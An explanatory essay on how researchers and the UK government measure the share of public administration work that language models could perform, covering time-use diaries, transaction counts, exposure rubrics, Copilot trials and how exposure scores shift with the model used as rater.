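# Measuring how much public administration work language models can perform

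## What the headline figures measure

Public administration is the work of officials in central and local government: deciding cases, answering correspondence, keeping records, advising ministers, regulating, buying goods and services, and managing the people who do all this. Much of it consists of reading and writing, which language models also do. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text in reply to a request. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, governments and researchers have tried to measure how much official work language models can perform. Several of the best-known measurements come from Britain, and they appear to disagree.

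*Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025) estimated that public sector workers in Great Britain spend about 41% of their time on activities that generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) could support. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) rated about 36% of the task content of the average UK Civil Service role as automatable. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), civil servants reported that Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a 7.4-hour day. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) found no evidence that the time the department's staff saved had raised productivity.

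These four findings describe different things, so they can all be true. The 41% and 36% figures are estimates of what a model could do. The 26 minutes is how much time staff believe they saved. The Department for Business and Trade was commenting on whether the organisation got more done.

Government announcements can blur what these figures measure. In June 2025, the UK government's press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* put the 26 minutes and the 41% on the same page, and described 41% of public sector time as "up to 41% of tasks". A share of tasks is different from a share of time because a task that takes a minute and a task that takes a week each count as one task. The two estimates of potential also measure different things. Onslow and colleagues covered the whole public sector, including schools and hospitals, and looked for work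 that AI could support, while Ledingham and colleagues covered only the Civil Service and looked for work that AI could perform.

### One letter

Suppose a parent writes to the Department for Education to ask about a rule on school places, and an official answers.

Drafting a reply to a letter is a task, meaning one identifiable piece of work within a job. An official's job also includes tasks such as logging the letter, finding the policy team that knows the rule and chasing that team for an answer. A state function is a whole service or duty of government, such as seeing that every child has a school place, and consists of many linked tasks across many jobs. A model that drafted perfect letters would leave most of this function unchanged, because somebody would still have to find the school places.

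Letters are also a small part of government work. The consultancy Public Digital (2026) puts them at 182,000 a year. According to the Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter*, a public record of a drafting tool, the department's staff used to spend about 30 minutes on each reply. At that rate, all 182,000 letters would take 91,000 hours, or the working year of roughly 55 full-time officials, in a civil service of more than 550,000 people. This estimate is crude because it applies one department's drafting time to every department and leaves out the time senior staff spend approving replies. Still, it shows why we need to know how much time a task takes before judging how important it is to automate.

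The 30 minutes is part of the baseline, which is the time, cost and quality of a task when officials do it without the model. The baseline quality may be low here. Public Digital's author judges that many replies, perhaps most, fall well short of a good standard, and blames the system more than the officials. Each policy team keeps a script of bullet points it has cleared for public use, and officials pick the ones closest to the question.

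Exposure is the estimated share of a task or job that a model could do or speed up. Ledingham and colleagues use a narrower definition, the share of a task's substantive content that current AI systems could perform, and state that this measures neither adoption nor effects on employment. A routine reply that draws on cleared wording has high exposure, even in a department that has banned the software.

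Net time saved is the baseline time minus the time the official spends using the model, checking its output and correcting it. Schools Week, in *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails*, reported the department's plans to cut drafting from 30 minutes to one. The net saving is less than 29 minutes, however, because an official still has to read the draft. Suppose that checking takes ten minutes and correcting takes four (both numbers are only for illustration). Then:

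net time saved = 30 − (1 + 10 + 4) = 15 minutes

If the draft is useless and the official starts again, the task takes 41 minutes instead of 30, because the official has also spent a minute on drafting and ten minutes on checking. The Department for Business and Trade allowed for such cases in its Copilot pilot by counting the time staff spent on unused output as a loss.

The same example can be scaled up to a working day. Schools Week reported that the tool might draft as much as 80% of the Department for Education's external correspondence. An official who answers two letters a day, and can use the tool for 80% of them, saves on average 2 × 0.8 × 15 = 24 minutes, a little over 5% of a 7.4-hour day. So a model may be able to write nearly all of a letter and still free only about a twentieth of the official's day, because the official must also check the drafts, answer letters unsuitable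 for the tool and do the rest of the job. We should therefore expect to see high exposure alongside modest time savings.

Output is what the organisation delivers, and quality-adjusted output weights that by how good it is. Here it would be the number of letters answered, how soon and how well. Whether the 24 minutes saved become output depends on how the official uses them. The public decides how many letters arrive, so a team without a backlog cannot answer more of them. It can reply sooner, write better replies, take on other work, manage with fewer people, or do none of these. In interviews with the Department for Business and Trade, some staff said they had used the time they saved for more strategic work, while others had attended training or gone for a walk at lunchtime.

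The department's evaluators found no robust evidence that time savings were leading to higher productivity, but this was not a key aim of their evaluation and they collected limited data on it. Their finding is therefore fairly weak evidence that productivity did not rise. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader survey of 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the USA, South Africa and the EU. Of those who used AI, 79% said it had improved their productivity, and only 29% said it had increased what their employer expected of them. One plausible reading, which would fit the department's finding, is that much of the gain stays with the individual worker. But the survey recruited through an online panel and measured opinions, not output.

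The quality of work can also change when the time it takes does not. The Department for Business and Trade observed a few staff writing emails, some with Copilot and some without. The average times were almost the same, at 7 minutes 30 seconds with Copilot and 7 minutes 43 seconds without. An analyst who did not know which emails were written with Copilot scored those emails 4.7 out of 5 for quality, against 3.5 for the others. The department ran only eleven such sessions across four kinds of task, so the scores are weak evidence. If the difference is real, measuring only time would have missed it. Conversely, a model that answers the parent's letter from the same cleared bullet points may produce the same unhelpful reply faster.

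### Assisting an official and replacing one

The tools in these examples assist officials rather than replace them. The Department for Education's tool shows its draft to a member of staff for review. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool* summarises the case and fills in the mandatory information, and staff review, amend and approve every letter. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), many users described Copilot's writing as a useful starting point that still needed human editing. A model that replaced the official would read the letter, write the answer and send it without anyone checking.

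These two arrangements require different evidence. For an assistant, the main measure is the official's time, and the quality of the result depends partly on the official's skill. For a model that works unaided, the measures are how often its replies are fit to send unchanged and how much harm the others do. Neither can be inferred from the other. A tool might halve the time spent on every letter and still be too unreliable for any letter to be sent unread. Or a model might write nine perfect replies out of ten, and the official would still have to read all ten unless there were a way to identify the bad one in advance.

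Government guidance, as well as the limits of the models, keeps officials involved. In *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, the UK government says that the software agents its staff configure must not make critical decisions without human expert insight. Refusing someone benefits surely counts as a critical decision, but explaining a published rule may not. The government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* also tells departments to label automated responses to the public as automated.

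The kind of software also matters. With a language model on its own, the official pastes the parent's letter into a text box and the model returns a draft. An office assistant puts a language model inside the programs that officials already use. Copilot, for example, works within Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service explains that it can search the documents the user has permission to open and use what it finds in its answer. It could look up the department's own guidance on school places before drafting a reply.

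An agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using software tools. It could open the parent's file, look up the rule, write the reply, send it and close the case. The UK government described similar plans for citizens in *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*. An agent might update the address on a digital driving licence, register someone with a new doctor and enrol them to vote in the right constituency. A national rollout could come from late 2027. Agents make replacement easier, but an agent can also wait for an official's approval before it sends anything. The large British trials tested an office assistant, so their results are a poor guide to how agents would affect the same work.

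### The order of measurement

Someone who wanted to know how much of this work models can perform, and who started from nothing, would need to take seven steps:

1. List the work: which tasks officials do, how often, and how long each one takes.
2. Score each task for what a model could do. This yields exposure.
3. Test models on the tasks themselves, for instance by giving a model a few hundred real letters and examining the replies.
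4. Run a trial with staff. The simplest kind asks users how much time they saved. A better one adds a comparison group, meaning similar staff without the tool, who show what would have happened anyway.
5. Check the quality of the work, preferably by blind comparison, in which the judges do not know whether a person or a model produced it.
6. Convert the net time saved into output and money.
7. Forecast which whole state functions could pass to machines, and when.

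The figures at the top of this page of British evidence each come from only part of this sequence.

One reason for keeping to the order is that the baseline is hard to recover once staff have the tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises departments to think about evaluation as early as possible when they design a project. The Department for Work and Pensions had no measurements from before its trial, so its evaluators had to compare users with non-users afterwards and adjust statistically for known differences.

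### Why the date matters

The main British trials ran within a few months of each other. The Government Digital Service's trial lasted from 30 September to 31 December 2024, the Department for Business and Trade's from October to December 2024, and the Department for Work and Pensions' from October 2024 to March 2025. Their results appeared between June 2025 and January 2026. The survey by Esnaashari and colleagues dates from March 2025 and appeared in November 2026. By the time readers see these results, the software they cover therefore tends to be old.

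Ledingham and colleagues checked how much a model's age affects exposure. Their scores come from eight models, the newest released in March 2026. When they rescored a sample of the tasks with earlier versions of two of these models, the scores were about 0.1 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the average task scores 0.39. That is a large shift for a single change of version. By December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and none of the figures above covers them.

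Better models should raise estimates of potential. It is less clear that they will raise time saved, at least while officials still read every draft. In the letter example, a model that never needed correcting would raise the saving from 15 minutes to 19, because the official would still spend ten minutes checking. To save more, the official would have to check less.

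## Listing the work and the time it takes

In practice, the list of work is a table with three columns: the task, how often officials do it, and how many minutes it takes each time. Multiplying the last two columns gives the total time spent on each task, which shows how much weight to give it.

Some child welfare agencies in the United States build tables like this because they need to know how many caseworkers to hire. For example, the North Carolina Division of Social Services' *Child Welfare Workload Study* (2023) began with a random moment survey, which asks staff at randomly chosen times what they are doing. The survey found that caseworkers spent 65.1% of their time on cases, or 108.3 of the 166.4 hours they work in a month. The study then measured the time spent on individual cases. Assessing a report of abuse or neglect took 16.8 hours a month, including 3.35 hours seeing the child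 and parents, 1.80 hours travelling and 3.18 hours writing up the case. A caseworker who did only assessments could therefore carry 108.3 ÷ 16.8 = 6.4 at a time.

With these numbers the agency can estimate what a tool is worth before buying it. If a model halved the writing-up time, an assessment would take 15.2 hours and the caseworker could carry 7.1 assessments. If it did all the writing-up and nobody checked it, the caseworker could carry 8.

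Even this table puts 5.39 of the 16.8 hours, about a third, under "all other activities" without describing them, so nobody can judge whether a model could do that work. The hours are also for cases handled to policy standards, which caseworkers may not meet in a bad week.

### Ready-made task lists

Researchers who have no such table usually start from a standard list of occupations. The best known is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that covers roughly 900 occupations. It lists the typical tasks of each occupation and rates how important each task is and how often workers do it, but it does not give the time each task takes. Neither rating can stand in for time, because an official who reads email every hour may still spend less time on it than on one long report a week. The entries also describe American jobs, and they are broad. A single entry covers everyone who interviews people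 about their eligibility for government programmes, whatever the programme.

The International Labour Organization's ISCO-08, the 2008 edition of its classification of the world's occupations, gives even less detail. Its main purpose is to let statisticians compare workforces across countries. It sorts all jobs into 436 groups and briefly describes typical tasks for each, without rating their frequency or importance. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) used ISCO tasks to describe British government services. They acknowledge that the list does not fit the UK public sector closely and that, without time data, they had to treat every task as taking equally long.

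Job adverts describe actual posts more closely, but employers write them to attract candidates, so they don't state how many hours each task takes and tend to leave out dull tasks.

### The ONS diaries

The main British source on hours is a pilot survey that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran from 2 to 12 February 2024. ONS offered each participant eight possible days, and they chose any two on which they worked. For each day they filled in an online time-use diary covering 24 hours, entering their main activity in ten-minute periods and up to five secondary activities in five-minute periods.

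ONS approached 4,774 people. Some had said in an earlier ONS survey that they worked in the public sector, and others had volunteered through their employer. In total, 1,915 people responded (40.1%) and produced 3,005 usable diaries. A follow-up article that ONS published in October 2024 gives 1,513 respondents but the same 40.1% response rate, which fits only the larger number.

ONS weighted the diaries to match the public sector workforce by age, sex, region, sector and pay, but not by working pattern, so it warns against adding up the daily figures into weekly or annual totals. Letting people choose their days could also skew the results, since someone who is very busy one day may well fill in the diary on another. The diaries covered only eleven days in February, so they cannot capture work that peaks at other times of year, such as exam marking.

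The October article divides activities into those specific to one service, such as teaching, policing or treating patients, and those common to all services, such as email, meetings and record-keeping. Service-specific work took 40% of working time and common work took 60%. The common work also includes research, data analysis and project management, so it is not all paperwork.

The split depends heavily on the job. Frontline workers, whose jobs tend to involve dealing directly with the public, spent 66% of their time on sector-specific work, while other staff spent 13%. Records management, which covers filing, note-taking, data entry, form-filling and reading documents, took 17% of non-frontline time and 6% of frontline time. Its share varied even more between services. *Working time in the public sector* (Nguyen, 2025) reports from the same survey that records management ranged from 2.5%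 of hours in secondary education to over 15% in prisons, probation and the courts.

The non-frontline figures are probably the better guide to work in government offices, but they include back-office staff in schools and hospitals and leave out officials who deal with the public all day.

Readers can also misread the averages. In its first bulletin, ONS reported that people spent an average of 2 hours 42 minutes a day on records management, more than a third of a 7.4-hour day. That average covers only people who recorded this work as a main activity, some of whom are professional records managers. Applying the average to the whole workforce would inflate the baseline several times over.

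A more basic problem is that the diaries record hours, not output. At 17% of a 7.4-hour day, a non-frontline worker spends about 75 minutes on records, but in that time they may have updated one file or twenty. The categories are also too coarse to isolate the tasks a language model can do. A model can draft a reply to a parent's letter about school places, but it cannot have an official's in-person conversation with a colleague, and the diaries count both as "communication", along with phone calls. They also split the work on a single letter, because logging it counts as records management.

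Still, the survey is valuable because ONS collected the diaries months before the large Copilot trials began, so they describe public sector work before most staff had an assistant like it. The diaries also provide the hours used to estimate that AI could support 41% of public sector time.

### Multi-tasking and workers' ratings

Public sector workers spent 16% of their time doing more than one thing at once, and frontline supervisors spent 20%. Records management was the most common activity during multitasking, at 49% of that time.

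It is hard to say how long a task takes when people do two things at once. Suppose an official spends an hour on the phone to a claimant and types notes throughout. If we count only the main activity, as ONS does in its headline estimates, the call took an hour and the notes took no time. If we count both, the official did two hours of work in one hour. ONS rightly tells readers not to add main and secondary activities together, but the main-activity figures alone understate how much record-keeping goes on. People were handling records alongside something else for about 8% of all working time (49% of 16%), and the headline share includes only the part of this that they entered as their main activity.

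Suppose a model takes the notes during an official's one-hour call. The call still lasts an hour, so the official may save no time, though they may listen better. An evaluator who counted note-taking as a separate hour of work would credit the model with saving that hour, even though the official's working day may be no shorter.

ONS asked workers how long each common activity took relative to what it needed. By their account, 72% of the time spent on common activities went on those that took about the right amount of time, 19% on those that took too much and 8% on those that needed more. Common activities make up 60% of working time, so the 19% is nearer 0.19 × 0.60 = 11% of all working time, though ONS's own article at one point describes it as 19% of workers' time, and Nguyen writes of processes that take up about a fifth of it.

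When workers say a task takes "too much time", that does not mean a language model could save the time. One health worker complained to ONS about having to print patient letters and put them in envelopes because the service had no secretaries, and a model would not help with the envelopes. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025), which commissioned the survey, distinguishes three possible complaints: another person or a machine could do the task just as well, the task is not a key part of the worker's role, or it is part of the role but takes up a disproportionate amount of time. The diary ratings do not show which of these a worker meant.

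The ratings can also suggest that a model would not save time. Nguyen reports that workers thought 41% of the time they spent on forms was too much, but that over 18% of the time they spent writing and reviewing reports was too little for the work. A model that speeds up report-writing may give those workers the time they lacked, so the reports would improve but the hours recorded in the diary would stay the same.

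Researchers also have to decide whether the baseline should include work that nobody needs. Research in Practice's *National Workload Action Group* (2025), a report on children's social workers in England, gives the example of case notes. Writing them is necessary, but struggling with a clumsy computer system or recording far too much detail is not. If the baseline is the time staff take to write over-long notes, a model that produces such notes quickly will score well, even though asking for shorter notes might save more time.

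### How much of social work is administration?

Estimates of how much time social workers spend on administration can vary widely with the definition of administration. BASW England (2023), the English branch of the British Association of Social Workers, surveyed its members online and campaigned on the result that they spend close to 80% of their time on administration and 20% in direct contact with children and families. Baginsky, Moriarty and colleagues (2010), in *Social Workers' Workload Survey*, had 1,153 social workers keep a diary for a week in 2009. Direct contact took 26% of their time, fairly close to the BASW figure, but recording took only 22%. Much of the rest went on other work for clients, including 13% on dealings with other agencies, and on training, lunch and general office business.

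The two sources roughly agree about direct contact but label the rest of the work differently. Some of the gap could reflect more than labeling, because the sources are fourteen years apart and the people who answer a campaign survey may be those with the strongest feelings about paperwork.

The diary is nonetheless the better baseline, because its 22% covers a particular activity that a model could help with. The 80% includes meetings and car journeys, so a model's time saving would not apply to all of it.

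Baginsky and colleagues also found that social workers with electronic recording systems spent 23% of their time recording, compared with 18% for those without. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the software may not be the cause. But the result is a reason not to assume that new office technology reduces the hours in the table.

### Counting transactions

Another way to list government work is by service instead of by worker. Straub and colleagues counted the transactions between UK central government and the public. They found 377 services across 57 organisations and put the total at about 965 million transactions a year. Checking whether a vehicle is taxed accounts for more than 600 million of these, partly because number-plate cameras run the check automatically.

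They had recorded volumes for only 118 of the services, many from a government data platform that closed in 2017. For the others, they estimated the volume from visits to the service's web page. These estimates make up 99 million of the 965 million, but they could make up a much larger share of the figure that matters, because it excludes the vehicle tax check.

The researchers classed 143 million transactions as complex, meaning they belong to services in which an official body has to make a decision, usually one that changes a government record. The term doesn't describe how difficult the work is. They read through all 377 services and picked out 201 that fit this definition, including passport applications but not pages of guidance.

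To judge whether these services were automatable, they read each one's web page and guidance and worked out the steps government would have to take to complete the service. They matched those steps to tasks from ISCO, on average about seven per service, and classed each task as routine or non-routine. A routine task is repetitive and follows rules a programmer could write down. Their index is, in effect, the share of a service's tasks that are routine, so a service with eight tasks, six of them routine, scores 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. The researchers took 0.75 from earlier work as the threshold for calling a service highly automatable. Of the 201 services, 149 reached it, and these account for 84% of the 143 million transactions.

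The 84% estimate is weaker than it looks, partly because it weights tasks equally regardless of how long they take. If the six routine tasks take two minutes each and the two that need judgement take half an hour each, 75% of the tasks are routine, but they take up only 12 of the 72 minutes. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting could push their estimate up or down. They also worked from public web pages without the departments' help and did not measure how much of the routine work computers already do.

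The 84% is not a finding about language models, since ordinary software has followed written rules for decades. The researchers assessed generative AI separately, in 20 services with a low share of routine tasks, and rated its potential as medium in 14 and high in one.

Counts of transactions also treat all cases as alike, so they miss changes in the time each case takes. Washington State DCYF's *Child Welfare Workload Model Legislative Report 2024-2025* reports that the department's open child welfare cases fell by 3% in a year, but each one needed more time because of new laws, court decisions and families with more serious problems. The department's staffing forecast still assumed that an investigator could take on eight new cases every 30 days, a figure nobody had updated since the department's creation in 2018. Its working group now recommends 6.4 every 60 days, less than half the old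 rate.

Straub and colleagues illustrate the size of the opportunity by supposing that government saves one minute on each highly automatable transaction:

143 million × 0.84 ≈ 120 million minutes ≈ 2 million hours

They take a working year to be 36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks, or about 1,690 hours, so 2 million hours is roughly 1,200 person-years. With a shorter year of 1,600 hours it would be 1,250. (Their abstract attaches the 1,200 to all 143 million complex transactions, which would actually give about 1,400.)

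The saving is small relative to the Civil Service, which employed 557,000 people in June 2026, according to ONS's *Public sector employment, UK* (2026). Some of them work part-time, so the Institute for Government's count of 523,185 full-time equivalents is a fairer comparison. The saving is about 0.2% of that count.

The study leaves out local government, the health service and the upkeep of existing claims, so it undercounts the work on which time could be saved. But the one minute saved per transaction is an assumption, and the result depends entirely on it. Government would have to save about 44 minutes on each transaction to free a tenth of the Civil Service's time from these transactions alone. We can't tell from a count of transactions whether they take that long to begin with.

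## Scoring tasks by what a model could do

Counts of hours and transactions measure how much work there is. To estimate how much of it a language model could do, researchers score each task and average the scores into an exposure index.

Making one takes four steps. The researcher picks a list of tasks and writes a rubric, which is the rule that raters follow when they score. People or models then apply the rubric to every task. Finally the researcher averages the scores for each job, giving more weight (w) to the tasks that matter more or take longer:

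exposure of a job = sum of (w × score) ÷ sum of w

Suppose an official spends 60 minutes drafting replies, 20 minutes logging letters and 40 minutes phoning policy teams, and that these tasks score 0.5, 1 and 0. Weighted by time, the official's exposure is (30 + 20 + 0) ÷ 120 ≈ 42%. If all three tasks counted equally, it would be 50%. Most published indices take their tasks from O*NET, which doesn't record the hours spent on each task, so they weight tasks by O*NET's importance ratings instead.

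### Could a model halve the time?

The most influential rubric comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Raters judge whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality, and put the task in one of four categories:

- E0: no exposure. The model would not halve the time, or the work would get worse.
- E1: direct exposure. A model on its own, in a chat window, would halve the time.
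- E2: exposure with added software. A model would halve the time only if somebody built a tool around it, for instance one that searches the department's files.
- E3: exposure with images. The model would also need to handle pictures. For the calculation, this category counts as E2.

The usual summary score, which the researchers call beta, gives direct exposure full weight and the software-dependent kind half:

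beta = share of tasks in E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks in E2

Drafting a reply to the parent's letter about school places took 30 minutes without the tool and 15 with it, including the time the official spent checking and correcting the draft. The tool halved the time but also needs the department's cleared wording, so the task belongs in E2 and scores 0.5. If the corrections had taken one minute longer, the tool would have saved only 14 minutes, less than half, and the task would have scored 0. A task that a model finishes in seconds scores no higher than one where it only just halves the time.

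The half weight on E2 and E3 is a convention, and it strongly affects the average task score. *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026) compares the original labels with those of seven other models on 16,956 O*NET tasks. The original labels put 41% of the tasks in E2 or E3, so raising the weight on those categories from 0 to 1 adds 41 percentage points to the average. The seven models put 12% to 24% of tasks there and labelled many of the others E0. These categories probably matter more in government than almost anywhere else, because little official work can go ahead without the case file.

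The labels also date from early 2023, when the publicly available models belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, although an early look at GPT-4 had prompted much of the research. Some tasks that scored 0 then would surely score higher now. Eloundou and colleagues describe exposure as technical capacity to make labour more efficient, and do not distinguish between helping a worker and displacing one.

### Workers' opinions and human abilities

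The International Labour Organization (ILO) built its index on ISCO, its own classification of jobs, so that it could cover countries that have no equivalent of O*NET. GPT-4 did most of the scoring for the first version, in 2023. For the 2025 version, Gmyrek and colleagues combined a model's predictions with a survey of workers and a review by experts. Their scores run continuously from 0 to 1, which removes the sharp cutoff at a 50% time saving. Ledingham and colleagues note that the reference points on the scale come from the workers and experts, not from the model alone.

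Clerical jobs score highest on the ILO index. The index is much less informative about government as such, because ISCO mostly groups people by the kind of work they do, not by employer. A records clerk in a tax office gets the same score as one in an insurance firm, whatever the law requires of the tax office.

The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) warns that workers often misjudge what a technology can do, out of fear or unfamiliarity, so their ratings of tasks may reflect their worries more than the technology's abilities. But they know more about what the job involves than a model can get from a one-line task description.

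Between 2018 and 2023, Felten and colleagues scored human abilities instead of tasks. Experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, assessed progress in particular uses of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, then rated how closely each use relates to each ability on O*NET's list, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning or a steady hand. Combining the assessments and ratings gives each ability an exposure score. A job's score is the average over its abilities, weighted by how much the job depends on each.

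An index of this kind can rank jobs, but it can't be multiplied by hours, because abilities such as inductive reasoning don't take up separate portions of an official's day. The ranking may also reflect AI less than it appears to. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI* argues that the scores of Felten and Eloundou mostly capture how much thinking a job involves, rather than manual work. An index that Webb built in 2020 from the wording of patents has almost no correlation with either (0.03 and −0.03). If the argument is right, these indices can show the obvious difference between work in a ministry and work on a building site, but they are much less useful for choosing between two desk jobs in the ministry.

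Even the broad ranking of occupations has changed with the method. In 2017 Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts which whole occupations computers could take over, and low-paid jobs looked most at risk, with a correlation of −0.56 between exposure and wages. The correlation is +0.54 for Felten's index and +0.42 for Eloundou's, according to the ILO. A department that worried about its clerks after seeing the 2017 scores would also have worried about its economists after seeing the later ones.

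### The 41% of public sector time

Unlike these indices, *Mapping the Potential*, the study behind the 41%, uses the hours of actual public servants. Hashem, Bright and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, compared each activity in the ONS diaries with what generative AI can do, and combined the result with the time staff spend on it.

For example, the UK government's press release on the study says teachers spend nearly 100 minutes a day planning lessons, and AI could support up to 75% of that. That is up to 75 minutes, or about 17% of a 7.4-hour day. The 41% comes from doing the same for every activity, adding up the minutes and dividing by total working time.

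*Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (Werner, 2025) estimates that the share is 49% in education and 33% in healthcare. The gap is plausible, since models can help with tasks like drafting worksheets but not with physical care such as changing a dressing. The share is 38% for frontline staff and 47% for everyone else, so frontline staff must account for about two thirds of the hours for the overall average to be 41%. The 41% figure therefore reflects work in schools, hospitals and police forces more than work in government offices, for which 47% is a better starting point.

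This estimate has the best weights of any here because they come from the diaries. Its scores are weaker evidence because they are judgements about what AI could do with activities the researchers did not watch anyone carry out. Where a diary category mixes work that suits a model with work that does not, the score is a guess at the proportions.

### When a model does the rating

A year earlier, the Tony Blair Institute, the think tank founded by the former prime minister, had published a lower figure in *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024). The report combined O*NET's tasks with British employment data and used a language model to judge what AI could do with each task. Dunton (2024) reported the results in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*. The institute estimated that AI could save around 20% of public sector workforce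 time, worth £10 billion a year by the end of the parliament that had just begun and £34 billion a year by the end of the next one. It also estimated that about 1.15 million jobs would be lost over two decades.

Britain has nearly six million public employees, so 1.15 million jobs is about 19% of them, almost the same as the share of time saved. Assuming that all the time saved turns into fewer posts would give roughly this figure, but task scores can't support that assumption.

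The press criticized the method. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) quoted an expert who said the researchers might as well have shaken a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The Institute replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results" and had built on earlier academic work.

Comparing these scores to a toy goes too far, because they do contain information. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, matched its users' requests to O*NET tasks. Its *Labor market impacts* reports that 97% of the use fell on tasks that Eloundou's scores rate as feasible, which would not happen if the scores were random.

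But the Tony Blair Institute's own defence is weak too. It described the model as a form of "the wisdom of the crowd", because the training data reflect the accumulated knowledge of the world's population. Crowds guess well when their members make different mistakes, which cancel out, but running a single model again mostly repeats the same mistakes. The crowd also knew little about this subject, because hardly anyone who wrote the training text had seen a language model process a benefit claim.

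The Institute tested its net benefits against different assumptions about the cost and speed of the rollout, and found them only somewhat sensitive. The net benefits also need to be tested against different choices of rater.

### The US federal workforce

Resh, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity*, studied 435 categories of US federal job, 308 of them white-collar. They object to single scores, which combine quite different effects, and to using tasks as the unit, because organisations rearrange tasks whenever the tools change. They instead score competencies, the knowledge, skills and abilities a job requires.

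Their system reads official job descriptions and picks out nine competencies for each job: three areas of knowledge, three skills and three abilities. A language model then scores each competency from 1 to 5 in three separate runs, one each for complementarity (AI helps and the official's role stays the same), augmentation (the official has to work differently) and substitutivity (AI does the work instead). The scores in the current version come from GPT-5.2, which the researchers ran in February 2026.

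Complementarity scored highest and substitutivity lowest. White-collar jobs averaged 3.46 for complementarity, 3.13 for augmentation and 2.66 for substitutivity. Clerical jobs scored highest on substitutivity: voucher examiners (who check claims for payment), secretaries and general clerks. Aircraft operation and wildlife refuge management scored lowest. Even in the clerical jobs, the researchers expect people to keep handling exceptions and compliance checks and to remain responsible for the final decision.

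Resh and colleagues conclude that claims of mass displacement confuse helping workers with replacing them. The distinction is good and would improve most indices, but the scores are weak evidence of how much federal work a model could do.

A score of 2.66 out of 5 is not a share, so it can't be multiplied by hours. Scoring competencies instead of tasks makes this worse, because nobody can time a competency. Before scoring, the model could also draw on a library that included the studies by Frey and Osborne, Felten, and Eloundou, so agreement with those studies would not be independent confirmation.

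Some scores also seem to confuse what a model could do with what the government should let it do. Cash processing gets the lowest possible substitutivity score, 1, because it demands close scrutiny and compliance with regulations. Machines have counted cash and reconciled accounts for decades. The need for scrutiny may well justify keeping a person in charge, but it isn't evidence that the software would fail.

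Finally, the paper's averages do not quite agree. The introduction gives overall averages of 3.56 for complementarity, 3.31 for augmentation and 2.38 for substitutivity. The results give separate averages for knowledge, skills and abilities, which range from 3.31 to 3.45 for complementarity, from 2.91 to 3.10 for augmentation and from 2.40 to 2.87 for substitutivity. Each overall average falls outside the matching range, which could not happen if it summarised the same scores. Both sets of averages put the three measures in the same order, and that order held when the researchers replaced GPT-5.2 with the older GPT-4o. However, both models come from OpenAI, and the researchers say that a fuller comparison across models is still to come.

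### Changing the rater

Exposure scores can change substantially when another company's model rates the tasks. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) kept Eloundou's rubric and the O*NET tasks and changed only the model that did the rating. The highest average exposure among the models was 3.6 times the lowest.

According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI*, the raters were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, alongside the original scores from GPT-4, and their estimates of the affected share of an average job's tasks ran from 14% to 51%. One model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51% there. Accountants were highly exposed if Claude did the rating and much less so if Gemini did. (IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), a comment by Yin, describes the 14% and 51% as shares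 of occupations with high exposure. The task reading fits better, because 51 ÷ 14 is the 3.6 that the researchers report for average exposure.)

Agreement on individual tasks fell as low as 57%, which is worse than it sounds, because raters who guessed would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If two raters agree on 57% of tasks and chance alone would produce 33%, then:

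kappa = (0.57 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.36

Ledingham and colleagues quote the same value from this research for Gemini and Claude. If two staff members marked applications with a kappa of 0.36, their department would probably consider that agreement too low and retrain them both.

Disagreement between raters can change the results of studies that use their scores. When Yin and colleagues estimated the effect of AI on employment in American counties, they found a statistically significant fall using one rater's scores and a rise that was not statistically significant using another's.

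British jobs give a similar picture. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) had nine models apply one rubric to identical tasks, and the share of jobs rated highly exposed ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The ranking of jobs varied much less between models than the level of exposure did. By contrast, Yin, at Northwestern, reported that the models' rankings barely correlated, so the safest reading is that rankings only sometimes stay similar when the model changes.

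Closer agreement between raters is possible. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026) had three newer models score nearly 18,000 tasks for whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by trial and reward. Their average exposure scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100, and each model gave a zero to about 43% of tasks. It is unclear whether this agreement comes from the rubric, which screens tasks before scoring them, or from the models, which may have grown more alike. The three models could also agree and be wrong. Averaging over several models, as the eight-model study of the Civil Service does, reduces the effect of each model's quirks but doesn't correct errors they share.

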